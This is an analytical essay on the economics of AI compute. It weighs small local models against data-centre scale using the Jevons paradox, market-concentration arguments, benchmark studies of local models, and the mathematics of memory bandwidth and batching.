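Another reason to want local AI is to depend less on foreign companies. *Looking beyond the cloud*, by the mobile-network trade body GSMA, notes that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. Most low- and middle-income countries rely on costly cloud services in the United States, China and Europe. A model that runs on a local phone or server would reduce that reliance, although the chip and the model would probably still come from abroad.

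The most detailed argument for small models concerns agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that handles invoices might read each one, look up the supplier, check the amount against an order and enter it in the accounts. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a paper from Nvidia's research division, argues that most such steps are too narrow and repetitive to need a large model. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

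Belcak and colleagues point out that a developer building an agent takes a model that can write poetry and explain physics, then writes pages of instructions to confine it to a few jobs. For one step of the invoice task, the model may only have to copy out a date and a total in a fixed format. A small model with extra training on that format could do this, and might be more reliable than a general model that occasionally uses a format the accounts software can't read. They would get the training examples from the agent itself. The developer records its calls to the large model, removes personal data, groups similar calls and trains a small model on each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The large model stays available for steps that need broad reasoning or open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of this approach, also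 recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for cases such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and very long documents.

One objection to using small models is that a larger model of the same generation usually handles language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that a developer can give the small model extra training, let it reason for longer, or break the task into easier steps. But longer reasoning uses some of the compute saved, and dividing a task well may require a capable model.

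Belcak and colleagues concede that a data centre might serve one large shared model more cheaply than many specialised small ones, because it is harder to keep each small model busy. They call this a valid view and say that "the jury is still out". They answer in part that new scheduling software lets large clusters run many models more flexibly, but that computing would still be centralised. Their argument is therefore stronger on how much compute a step needs than on where the step will run.

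### Growth: the Jevons paradox

Victorian Britain had a similar debate about coal. Many people feared that the country would run out, and optimists replied that better steam engines would burn less of it. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons disagreed with the optimists. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) explains his argument that a more efficient engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels and buy more engines. The extra use offsets some of the coal saved and can offset more than all of it, in which case better engines increase the country's coal use.

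This stronger outcome is known as the Jevons paradox, though Digitopoly objects that it is only counterintuitive, not self-contradictory. Whether it occurs depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. Suppose an improvement lets a chip produce *g* times as many answers with the same compute, and the price of an answer falls to 1/*g* of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity of *e*, the number of answers grows by a factor of *g*ᵉ. Each answer needs 1/*g* as much compute as before, so total compute changes by a factor of *g*ᵉ ÷ *g*, or *g*ᵉ⁻¹. It rises if *e* is above 1 and falls if *e* is below 1.

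If each answer needs a tenth as much compute, an elasticity of 1.5 means people ask for about 32 times as many answers and total compute rises to 3.2 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, they ask for 3.2 times as many answers, and total compute falls to 32% of its old level. The calculation assumes companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If they kept prices the same, use would not change and total compute would fall to a tenth.

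In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reported low cost led investors to doubt the value of large data centres and their chips. A week later, on 27 January, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible, according to Fortune (2025).

Use will rise at any elasticity above zero, but demand for chips will rise only if the elasticity is above 1. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* is sceptical of technology bosses' conclusion that DeepSeek's progress would mean more demand for data centres and Nvidia chips. Digitopoly interprets Nadella's claim more modestly, as a warning not to assume that demand for GPUs would fall much, if at all. Microsoft had put tens of billions of dollars into data centres and needed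 investors to believe that they would keep their value. Digitopoly nonetheless finds the economics sound. It adds that if better methods make models cheaper to run, people will run them more, so demand for inference chips could rise even if developers needed fewer chips for training.

Epoch AI, which has no such investment to protect, also expects strong demand. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (25 May 2026) compares estimates of how many tokens the world's chips can produce with rough indicators of demand for them. It concludes that demand is probably growing several times faster than capacity and that a shortage is likely near, if it hasn't already begun.

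Harder tasks are a large part of the reason. Epoch calculates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GPUs of two recent types sold by the end of 2025 could together generate about 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. That assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output. If each request has 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long programming session, and the output stays the same length, the same chips can generate only about 500 million tokens a second because they have far more text to process and keep in memory. Switching entirely from the shorter requests to the longer ones would therefore cancel out a 40-fold gain in efficiency.

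Epoch stresses that the demand estimates are highly uncertain. The available counts of tokens mix large models with small ones, and falling prices have encouraged some of the growth. Greater efficiency attracts new uses by making large models more capable, but it also lets small models take over old uses. If the shortage comes, Epoch expects the price of the largest models to rise. Most people would move to smaller, cheaper models, and the largest would be used for work such as programming, where the results justify the expense.

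### Concentration: the advantage of scale

AI chips can become more varied while the number of owners stays the same. The economic argument for this starts with fixed costs. A company spends about the same to train a model whether one person uses it or 100 million do, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. If training cost $1 billion, a company with 10 million users would need $100 per user to recover it, while a company with 100 million would need $10. The larger company could charge less or spend more on its next model.

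Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, conclude that these economies of scale, together with savings from using the same data and staff for many products, may push the market towards fewer companies. They also worry about tipping, in which a leader pulls so far ahead that rivals can't catch up. An earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), limits this expectation to the most capable models. They expected "competition to be quite intense" among models behind the frontier. Most small models are in that group, so strong competition among them would not refute the concentration view.

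Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration, where a company takes over its suppliers or customers or enters their business. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study, mentions growing incentives for AI companies to combine with microchip and data providers, and with makers of consumer products that use AI.

Fixed costs favour large companies in chip design as well. Suppose it costs $500 million to design an accelerator and write its software. That adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip for a company that needs 10,000 of them, but only $250 for one that needs 2 million. Only very large users of compute can justify the expense, which helps explain why Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have custom chips and most of their customers don't. A custom chip also gives its owner more bargaining power with Nvidia, because the owner can credibly threaten to buy fewer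 GPUs. A small company can seldom make that threat, since it would have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar chip. By this reasoning, Nvidia could lose much of its market while the ownership of compute became more concentrated.

That last step extends Korinek and Vipra's argument from models to chips, and it isn't conclusive. Google rents its TPUs to other companies, and start-ups such as Groq and Cerebras sell services that run on their own chips. Smaller firms may therefore get more choice and lower prices even if they own no more hardware.

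The market for models has also been more open than Korinek and Vipra first expected. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and the best were close substitutes. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the model in fourth place. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Karpathy says rivals can coexist partly because customers can easily switch between models, as if their house were connected to six electricity companies.

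Korinek and Vipra cite Elon Musk's company xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its foundation, as evidence that newcomers can enter the market if they are willing to spend enough. But very few companies can spend that much. Half a dozen companies may compete fiercely for customers and still own most of the world's AI compute between them. In the journal version of their paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra write cautiously that economies of scale "may create" a tendency towards concentration.

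How much this matters depends on how useful AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade, in which case its market structure would matter little to the economy. But if AI could do any mental work that people do, "the market for foundation models would be the entire economy". They fear that whoever controlled such systems would gain political as well as commercial power.

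### How the views can fit together

The history of the PC supports more than one of these views. Sinofsky (2026), in *Death of Software. Nah*, recalls that people first underestimated the PC and then predicted that it would do away with mainframes and data centres. Sinofsky used to run Microsoft's Windows division and now writes for a firm that invests in AI. His evidence is mostly personal recollection, but the outcome he describes is familiar. The number of PCs grew from under 100 million to nearly 1 billion in the run-up to the internet, and data centres expanded too, because people connected their PCs to them. Operators also filled data centres with hardware developed for PCs. Qualcomm's adaptation of its NPU design for servers repeats that pattern on a small scale.

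AI could go the same way. The change in the compute that data centres need equals the growth in total requests, times the share of requests they keep, times the change in compute per remaining request. Suppose requests grow tenfold and devices take 80% of them. Data centres then handle twice as many requests as before. If those are the harder ones, and each takes three times as much compute as the average request did before, data centres need 10 × 0.2 × 3 = 6 times as much compute. Supporters of dispersal could cite the majority of requests running on devices, while supporters of growth could cite the new buildings. If devices take 80% of requests, data centres shrink only when the growth in requests times the change in compute per remaining request is less than 5.

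Saad-Falcon and colleagues take roughly this middle position. Like Epoch, they start from the premise that demand is growing too fast for cloud companies to keep up, and they use it to argue for local AI. They describe devices as a complement to data centres and propose software that sends each question to whichever can answer it. Epoch expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which also fits this position, although those users might still access the models through the same data centres.

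A few companies could dominate AI computing whether total demand grows or work moves to devices. Growing demand would benefit the companies that can afford to build the next computing cluster. If work moves to devices, these companies may still train the models that the devices run. Belcak and colleagues suggest that developers can improve a small model by training it to imitate a large one, a process called distillation. A small model improved this way depends partly on whoever owns the large one. Apple, Google and Microsoft also control the operating systems on most phones and laptops, which gives them considerable influence over which models come installed.

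The three views conflict only in their stronger claims. If Brock is right that the world will need fewer data centres, the growth view is wrong, at least for AI. If small organisations can train and run their own competitive models on chips they own, the concentration view is wrong.

### What divides them

The most basic disagreement is about what small models can do. Supporters of dispersal expect most useful work to consist of ordinary questions and narrow steps that small models can already handle or soon will. Supporters of growth expect people to move on to harder work as soon as the old work becomes cheap. The share of today's questions that a laptop can answer doesn't settle the disagreement, because the remaining questions may use most of the compute and future questions may be different.

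Even a capable small model may stay in the data centre if it is cheaper to run there. A device's owner has already paid for it, but a data centre can process requests in batches and keep its chips busy all day. Which is cheaper depends on the price of electricity, the number of requests, and whether the owner would have bought such a powerful device anyway.

Savings per answer become savings overall only if total demand doesn't grow enough to offset them. Jevons's reasoning allows either result, so settling the question requires measuring the elasticity of demand, or how strongly use responds to price. That elasticity may also change over time. Early price cuts might increase use much more than later ones, or a cheaper model might suddenly make a new kind of product worthwhile.

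Training could sustain demand for large clusters whatever happens to inference. A developer that wants the best model may still need a large cluster to train it, even if every customer runs the finished model on a phone. This reason for large clusters weakens if developers learn to train across many smaller sites, or to get most of their improvements from smaller runs. But by the Jevons argument, cheaper training might also lead them to run more experiments on the clusters they have.

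Ownership is separate from all of these. A new chip may take sales from Nvidia, but its effect on market power depends on who can buy or rent it, and on what terms. If Google replaces a million GPUs with a million equivalent TPUs of its own, the variety of chips increases but Google's share of the compute stays the same.

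## How much AI work small models can do on local hardware

The dispersal view depends on small models being good enough for most of what people ask, and they have improved quickly. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would average 25%. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61%, according to an Epoch AI table. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch lists as over 200 times larger, scored 31%.

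### How small models became capable

One cause is distillation. In its simplest form, a large "teacher" model answers many questions, and a small "student" model trains on the answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. If a training sentence reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training shows the student only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher that gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% also shows that "Sydney" is a plausible mistake and "Tuesday" is not, so the student gets more information from the same sentence.

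In January 2025, DeepSeek used its large model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In Epoch's table, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with about 33 billion parameters scores 47% on GPQA-Diamond, and the R1-trained model of the same size scores 62%. Both need the same memory, but the R1-trained model works through a problem at length before answering, so it needs more compute per question. Making it also required R1, which took a large cluster to train.

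Developers also train small models on much more text than before. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, and that Alibaba used ten times as much for Qwen2.5 14B a year later. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens for the Llama model and 18 trillion for the Qwen model. The developer pays for the extra training once, and generating each token of an answer takes about as much compute as before. Developers have improved the text too, by filtering out poor web pages, adding more mathematics and code, and having large models write practice problems.

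Quantisation stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.70, −0.23, 0.08 and −0.41. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The developer divides each weight by a shared scale of 0.1 and rounds to get 7, −2, 1 and −4. When the chip needs the weights, it multiplies by the scale and gets 0.70, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.40, close to the originals. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 4. The scales also take up space, so Epoch allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, which brings the total to about 4.3 gigabytes.

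The rounding makes models somewhat less accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and found that each step down lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. On SuperGPQA, an exam covering 285 graduate subjects, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4. They conclude that size matters more than precision, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored only 48.5% at 16 bits. The half-point gap between the larger model at 4 bits and the smaller one at 16 is weak support for this, since it is about the size of the sampling error. Those two versions also need 7 and 8 gigabytes of memory respectively, so a laptop owner would lose little by choosing either.

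### A million questions

In their main experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, two of whom work at the cloud company Together AI, tested more than 20 local models available in October 2025 on about a million questions. Half the questions came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest from NaturalReasoning, a set of problems in subjects such as physics and mathematics. Another 26,500 came from SuperGPQA and 12,000 from MMLU Pro, a general knowledge exam. Each test consisted of one question and one reply.

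Three of the four sets came with reference answers. WildChat didn't, because many of its prompts ask for things like stories or advice. For those, another AI model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, and the group counted the reply as correct if it won or tied.

The study's metric, intelligence per watt, is the share of correct answers divided by the chip's average power draw. The table gives each year's best pairing of local model and hardware, with the power draw that the published scores imply.

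| Year | Model and hardware | Correct answers | Implied power | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 0.0008 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Accuracy grew 3.1-fold, which the group credits to better models, and power fell by a factor of 1.7, which it credits to better hardware.

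Accuracy per watt ignores time, so a slow chip can score very well. The group ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro, which drew 9.5 watts, and on a Mac, which drew 240. The phone's accuracy per watt was seven times the Mac's, but it took 37 seconds per question against the Mac's 3.5 and answered 38% correctly against 44.5%. Its lead was only about twofold in accuracy per joule, which accounts for time. Each question used about 350 joules on the phone, so a typical phone battery, which holds around 50,000, would run out after roughly 140 questions. The group sees phones as suitable for only the lightest questions. Memory is a further limit, as this phone has 8 gigabytes for everything it runs.

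### What the 88.7% figure assumes

The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of single questions. No single model reached that figure, which assumes that a program always sends each question to the local model that will answer it best.

With so many models, some will answer questions correctly by luck. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, each would score 10%, but at least one would be right on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of the questions. Real models do much better than guessing and often make the same mistakes, so luck adds far less here, but it still adds something. The local models together beat the best of three cloud models on three of the four question sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this comes from picking the best of a larger group.

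The 71.3% for the best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is more realistic, but that model needs a big machine. It has about 120 billion parameters and counts as local only because the study limits active parameters, not the total. The group ran it on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with 128 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b takes up about 12 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and could just about run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. It answered an average of 66.7% of questions correctly across the four question sets, compared with 72.0% for the larger version and 80.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best cloud model in the test. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model managed 58.3%. About two-thirds is therefore a fairer estimate for a good laptop than 88.7%.

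Some of the underlying scores are doubtful. On WildChat, gpt-oss-120b won or tied 89.2% of its comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied 81.9%. That ranking is hard to believe and suggests that the judging model missed differences people would notice. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing replies with its own.

The results for NaturalReasoning conflict as well. One chart shows the local models together answering 88.3% of it, while a table in the appendix gives 63.0%. The lower figure can't be quite right either, because the text gives 64.9% for the best single model, and the models together can't answer fewer questions than the best one alone. The later simulation of a whole system assumes that local models can handle 80.7% of questions, which is the average of the appendix's figures for WildChat (98.4%) and NaturalReasoning.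 That makes 80.7% the safer number to quote for what local models can handle when each question goes to the best model for it.

Results also vary by subject. Local models handled over 93% of questions in creative fields but only 60% in architecture and engineering. They failed 95% of the time on about a sixth of the reasoning problems in a graded sample, and the local models of 2025 did hardly better on these problems than those of 2023.

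### Macs against data-centre chips

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models on data-centre chips, one question at a time. Compared with Apple's M4 Max, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times the accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. SambaNova's SN40L delivered up to 1.8 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 6.5 to 7.4 times its accuracy per joule. The M4 Max figures are for its GPU and do not cover NPUs, the chips that manufacturers promote for local AI.

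The Mac's power readings look wrong. Dividing each Qwen3 model's accuracy by its published accuracy per watt gives about 350 watts for the Mac's GPU and 250 for the B200. Yet the paper gives a range of 145 to 1,000 watts for its test machines, and the 145 must be the Mac, since every other chip in that group is listed at 295 or more. If the Mac drew 145 watts, it would beat the B200 on accuracy per watt by a factor of about 1.7. The test conditions favour the Mac, though, because a data centre would normally batch its requests, and batching raised the B200's accuracy per joule at least 11-fold in the paper's own trial. The B200's published 1.4-fold lead is therefore a poor guide to which hardware is more efficient in real use.

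### The routing simulation

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one day with 80.2 million questions to test their proposal of splitting questions between devices and data centres. A program called a router chose a model for each question. Four small models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, ran on M4 Max machines, and Qwen3-235B ran on Nvidia H200s in batches of 16. Compared with sending everything to the large model, a perfect router saved 80.4% of the energy and 77.3% of the compute. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64.3% of the energy and 61.8% of the compute. The group also reports a 59% cost saving, but they calculated it from list prices for hosted models, with the smallest priced at zero, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running a Mac.

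The imperfect router's result is simply 80% of the perfect router's (0.8 × 80.4 = 64.3). The simulation assumes that the router's only mistake is to send easy questions to the large model, which answers them well but uses more computing. A real router would also send some hard questions to a small model. Then either the user gets a wrong answer, or the system has to notice the error and run the question on the large model as well.

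Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than to local hardware. A cloud company could therefore save about as much by running the four small models in its own data centre, and it might save more, given how much batching helps. The simulation is good evidence that many questions need less compute than they now get, but much weaker evidence that the remaining compute will move to local hardware.

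### Months behind the frontier

Another way to judge local models is by how long they take to catch up with the best models of any kind. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the leading models with the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that fit on a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The lag was about 7 months on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU Pro, 6 months on an index that combines several tests, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer than tests show because developers tune small models for particular tests. The LM Arena result also suggests a longer lag.

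Epoch's method also assumes short texts. Epoch calculates that the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with room for a key-value cache of 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer. On the same assumptions, a cache of that length would reduce the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

Between January and May 2026, the best open model of any size was on average four months behind the best closed one, according to Epoch AI, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one isn't clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks even six months may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release everything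 they have.

These results have little bearing on local hardware, since the best open models are mostly far too large for it. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, would take up about 540 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that its successor, Kimi K3, and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. That matters a great deal for competition between AI companies, but a user would still need a server to run a model of Kimi's size.

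Epoch's table includes one model that a gaming GPU could hold. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and scores 144.9 on Epoch's general index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 ten months earlier, and the best closed model of February 2026 scored 156.6. The small model's score is uncertain by several points in each direction, but a lag of ten months or a little more is close to what Epoch found in 2025. So small models have kept improving but remain about as far behind the best models as they were then.

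*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects to any single number of this kind because the tasks that matter change every 12 to 18 months, and developers of closed models are moving into areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get and good tests are scarce. It also reports that open models are less reliable on long texts in everyday use. A small model might match last year's best model on last year's tests and still fail at the work people now pay for.

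### Long automated tasks

Much of that newer work consists of long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the rates are 60% and 0.6%. A difference in reliability that is hard to notice in a chat can therefore determine whether a long task succeeds.

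Saad-Falcon and colleagues included a brief test of such tasks, which they call a sanity check. They compressed an open model, MiniMax-M2.5, to fit the 128-gigabyte Mac and compared it with the uncompressed model on eight H100s. The compressed model completed 14.2% of 165 assistant tasks that required tools, compared with 16.4% for the uncompressed one. On 80 command-line tasks, the scores were 37.5% and 39.7%. The Mac took 11 times as long but lost little accuracy, though most of the tasks failed on both machines. Since both machines ran the same model, the test doesn't compare local models with the best closed ones.

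*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The best open model matched GPT-5 overall and was much cheaper and faster. It did worse on the longest tasks, which require planning over many steps while keeping to a set of constraints, though GPT-5 wasn't reliable on those either. GPT-5 was nine months old by then, so the overall tie is roughly in line with the usual lag. These results fit Belcak and colleagues' argument that small models can handle an agent's routine steps while a large one does the planning.

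Long texts are a particular weakness of small models. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which describes a family of small models trained to use tools, reports that research tasks can require more text than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can take in. Software can help by shortening or discarding old material during the task. In *Context Language Models* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to about 32,000 tokens at a time scored 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research questions. The best rival method, which summarises earlier text, scored about 53% with the same model. A model of that size fits on a gaming GPU, so this is one of the more encouraging results for local agents.

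How much work a small model can do also depends on the program around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness writes the model's instructions, runs its tools and keeps track of the task (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Some harnesses require a model to write every command in exactly the right format and correct its own mistakes. Small models often fail to do this, and users can't always see the resulting failures. A hidden failure is worse than an error that stops the assistant, particularly if it is handling someone's accounts.

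Developers are now building small models specifically to run on local hardware. Meta designed the model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) to carry out long tasks entirely on consumer hardware. It combines 4-bit weights with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so the chip reads the weights less often. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters for local assistants and coding tools, and reports that the 7-billion-parameter model outperforms most others of similar size. These claims come from the developers, and outperforming other small models doesn't show that a model can replace a large one.

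### A share of queries is not a share of compute

Data centres might lose very little work even if devices could handle 80% of all requests. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are simple questions that use 1 unit of compute each, and the other 20 are long tasks that use 50 units each. The total is 80 + (20 × 50) = 1,080 units. Moving all 80 simple requests onto devices would reduce the data centres' compute by about 7% (80 ÷ 1,080).

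These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much compute the hard requests need. If they need 5 units each, the same move removes 44% of the compute, and if every request needs the same amount, it removes 80%. The routing simulation sent 80.7% of questions to small models and saved 77.3% of compute, near the top of this range, because all of its requests were single questions. Real requests vary more in the compute they need. Epoch estimates that long programming requests can take 40 times as much chip capacity as short ones, so a ratio of 50 between hard and easy requests is plausible for some users, and an agent may make dozens of such long requests for a single task.

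Most published usage data counts messages. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found 77% of ChatGPT queries involve practical guidance, information or writing, tasks that small models do fairly well. The 77% figure doesn't show how much of OpenAI's compute those queries use.

AI companies could use their own records to estimate how much of today's compute local models could replace. For each request, they would need the number of tokens in and out, including any reasoning hidden from the user, along with the model's active parameters and whether the request was one step in a longer task. They could then sample requests in proportion to the compute they used, so that a request using 50 units was 50 times as likely to be chosen as one using 1, and rerun the sample on models that fit on an ordinary laptop. The estimate would be the percentage of sampled requests with acceptable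 results.

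## Whether an answer costs less on a device or in a data centre

A small model that answers well enough can run either on the user's own device or on a shared chip in a data centre. Running it on the device often costs less if the user has already bought the device for other reasons. Otherwise the data centre is usually cheaper, because many users share the cost of its chips.

### The speed limit for one user

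A chip has to read every active weight from memory to generate each token. Its speed for a single user therefore can't exceed the number of bytes it can read per second (its memory bandwidth) divided by the size of the active weights in bytes.

An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes. Apple (2024) lists up to 546 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for the M4 Max, a chip for its more expensive Macs, so the chip can generate at most 136 tokens a second with this model. NVIDIA lists 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200, which gives a limit of 1,200 tokens a second. Apple (2026) says only that the chip in the iPhone 18 Pro, a current phone, has 50% more bandwidth than its predecessor. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) puts the predecessor at 76.8 gigabytes a second, so the new phone should reach about 115 gigabytes a second, which gives a limit of about 29 tokens a second.

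That is several times faster than most people read, so a phone is fast enough for a short chat. The phone is slow for a model that reasons at length. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 11 minutes on the phone, two and a half minutes on the M4 Max and 17 seconds on an H200 with no other users.

Actual speeds are lower than memory bandwidth alone would allow. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured about 17 tokens a second on Google's Pixel 8 Pro phone with a Qwen2.5 model of only 0.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up 1 gigabyte, so even a phone with 51 gigabytes a second of bandwidth could in theory write 51 tokens a second. The paper also measured nearly 23 tokens a second with the Qwen model of the same size from two generations earlier, though that model was much worse at mathematics.

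For one user, an H200 is about nine times as fast as an M4 Max, but it costs far more and draws up to 700 watts. Its cost advantage comes from serving many people at once.

### How many users can share a chip

Batching lets the chip read the weights once and use them for everyone in the batch. Let *P* be the number of parameters, *b* the bytes per parameter, *W* the memory bandwidth and *F* the number of operations the chip can do per second. Reading the weights takes *P·b/W* seconds, however many users there are. Computing one token for each of *B* users takes 2·*P·B/F* seconds, by the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token. The two times are equal when

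*B* = *F·b* / (2·*W*).

When a chip serves only a few users at once, its arithmetic units are idle part of the time until data arrives from memory, so another user adds almost no delay. Once there are enough users to keep those units fully busy, each extra user slows everyone down.

The H200 can perform 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, half the figure in NVIDIA's data sheet, which assumes 2:4 sparsity. At 8 bits, *b* is 1, so *B* = (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 4.8 × 10¹²), or about 206 users. With 8 gigabytes of weights, the chip could generate 600 tokens a second for one user or, in this simple model, for each of 206 users. Serving 206 users would cut the cost per token by a factor of 206.

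*P* cancels out of the formula, so the break-even number of users is the same for a dense model of any size. A laptop with an NPU that performs 40 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 102 gigabytes a second breaks even at about 98 users with 4-bit weights. It could share its weights among about half as many users as an H200 could, but it normally has only one.

The simple model leaves out the key-value cache, which stores results for the text so far. Each user has a different conversation, so the chip must read a separate cache for each. If each cache takes up *K* bytes, reading the weights and all the caches for one round of tokens takes (*P·b* + *B·K*)/*W* seconds. Total output therefore cannot exceed 1 + *P·b/K* times the output for a single user, however many users share the chip.

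At 16 bits, Llama 3 8B's cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. The table shows the result for an H200 that holds 8 gigabytes of weights and as many caches as will fit in the rest of its 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Text stored per user | Cache per user | Users who fit | Total tokens per second, at most | Gain over one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.54 GB | 247 | 8,400 | 15-fold |
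| 32,000 tokens | 4.3 GB | 30 | 1,050 | 2.7-fold |
| 128,000 tokens | 17.2 GB | 7 | 260 | 1.4-fold |

Sharing a GPU among many requests still saves a lot of energy when conversations are short. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' batching trial on Nvidia's B200, the energy per question for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 6,449 joules to 548 when the GPU handled 64 requests at a time, because the GPU's power rose only from 255 watts to 883.

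With very long conversations, most of the benefit of batching disappears for a model this small. That should help devices, since long tasks are a growing part of AI work. But the device has to store the cache too, and 17 gigabytes is more than a phone's entire memory. Developers are also shrinking the cache, for example by having some layers share one, as in a model for phones described by Apple (2025). A smaller cache makes long texts more practical on a device, but it also restores some of the data centre's gain from batching.

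In all three rows of the table, each user gets about 35 tokens a second, only slightly more than the new iPhone's limit. A customer of a busy data centre might therefore notice little difference in speed from the phone.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large systems

In a mixture-of-experts model, users in the same batch often need different weights. Suppose each layer has 256 experts and every token uses 8 of them. A batch of 32 tokens needs 256 expert calculations, an average of one per expert. If the experts are chosen at random, the chip has to read about 160 of them, most for only one or two tokens, so batching saves little. The system needs about 6,600 users at once (206 × 32) for each expert to receive 206 tokens, the H200's break-even number.

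A single H200 could not hold that many conversations or the weights of a very large model, so the operator spreads the experts over many chips. DeepSeek described such a system in early 2025, in an overview of how it serves its V3 and R1 models. These have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and use 8 of 256 experts in each layer. To write answers, DeepSeek groups 144 GPUs into one unit, and each GPU holds two of a layer's selectable experts and one that every token uses. DeepSeek's reason is that, with so few experts active per token, only a very large batch gives each expert enough work.

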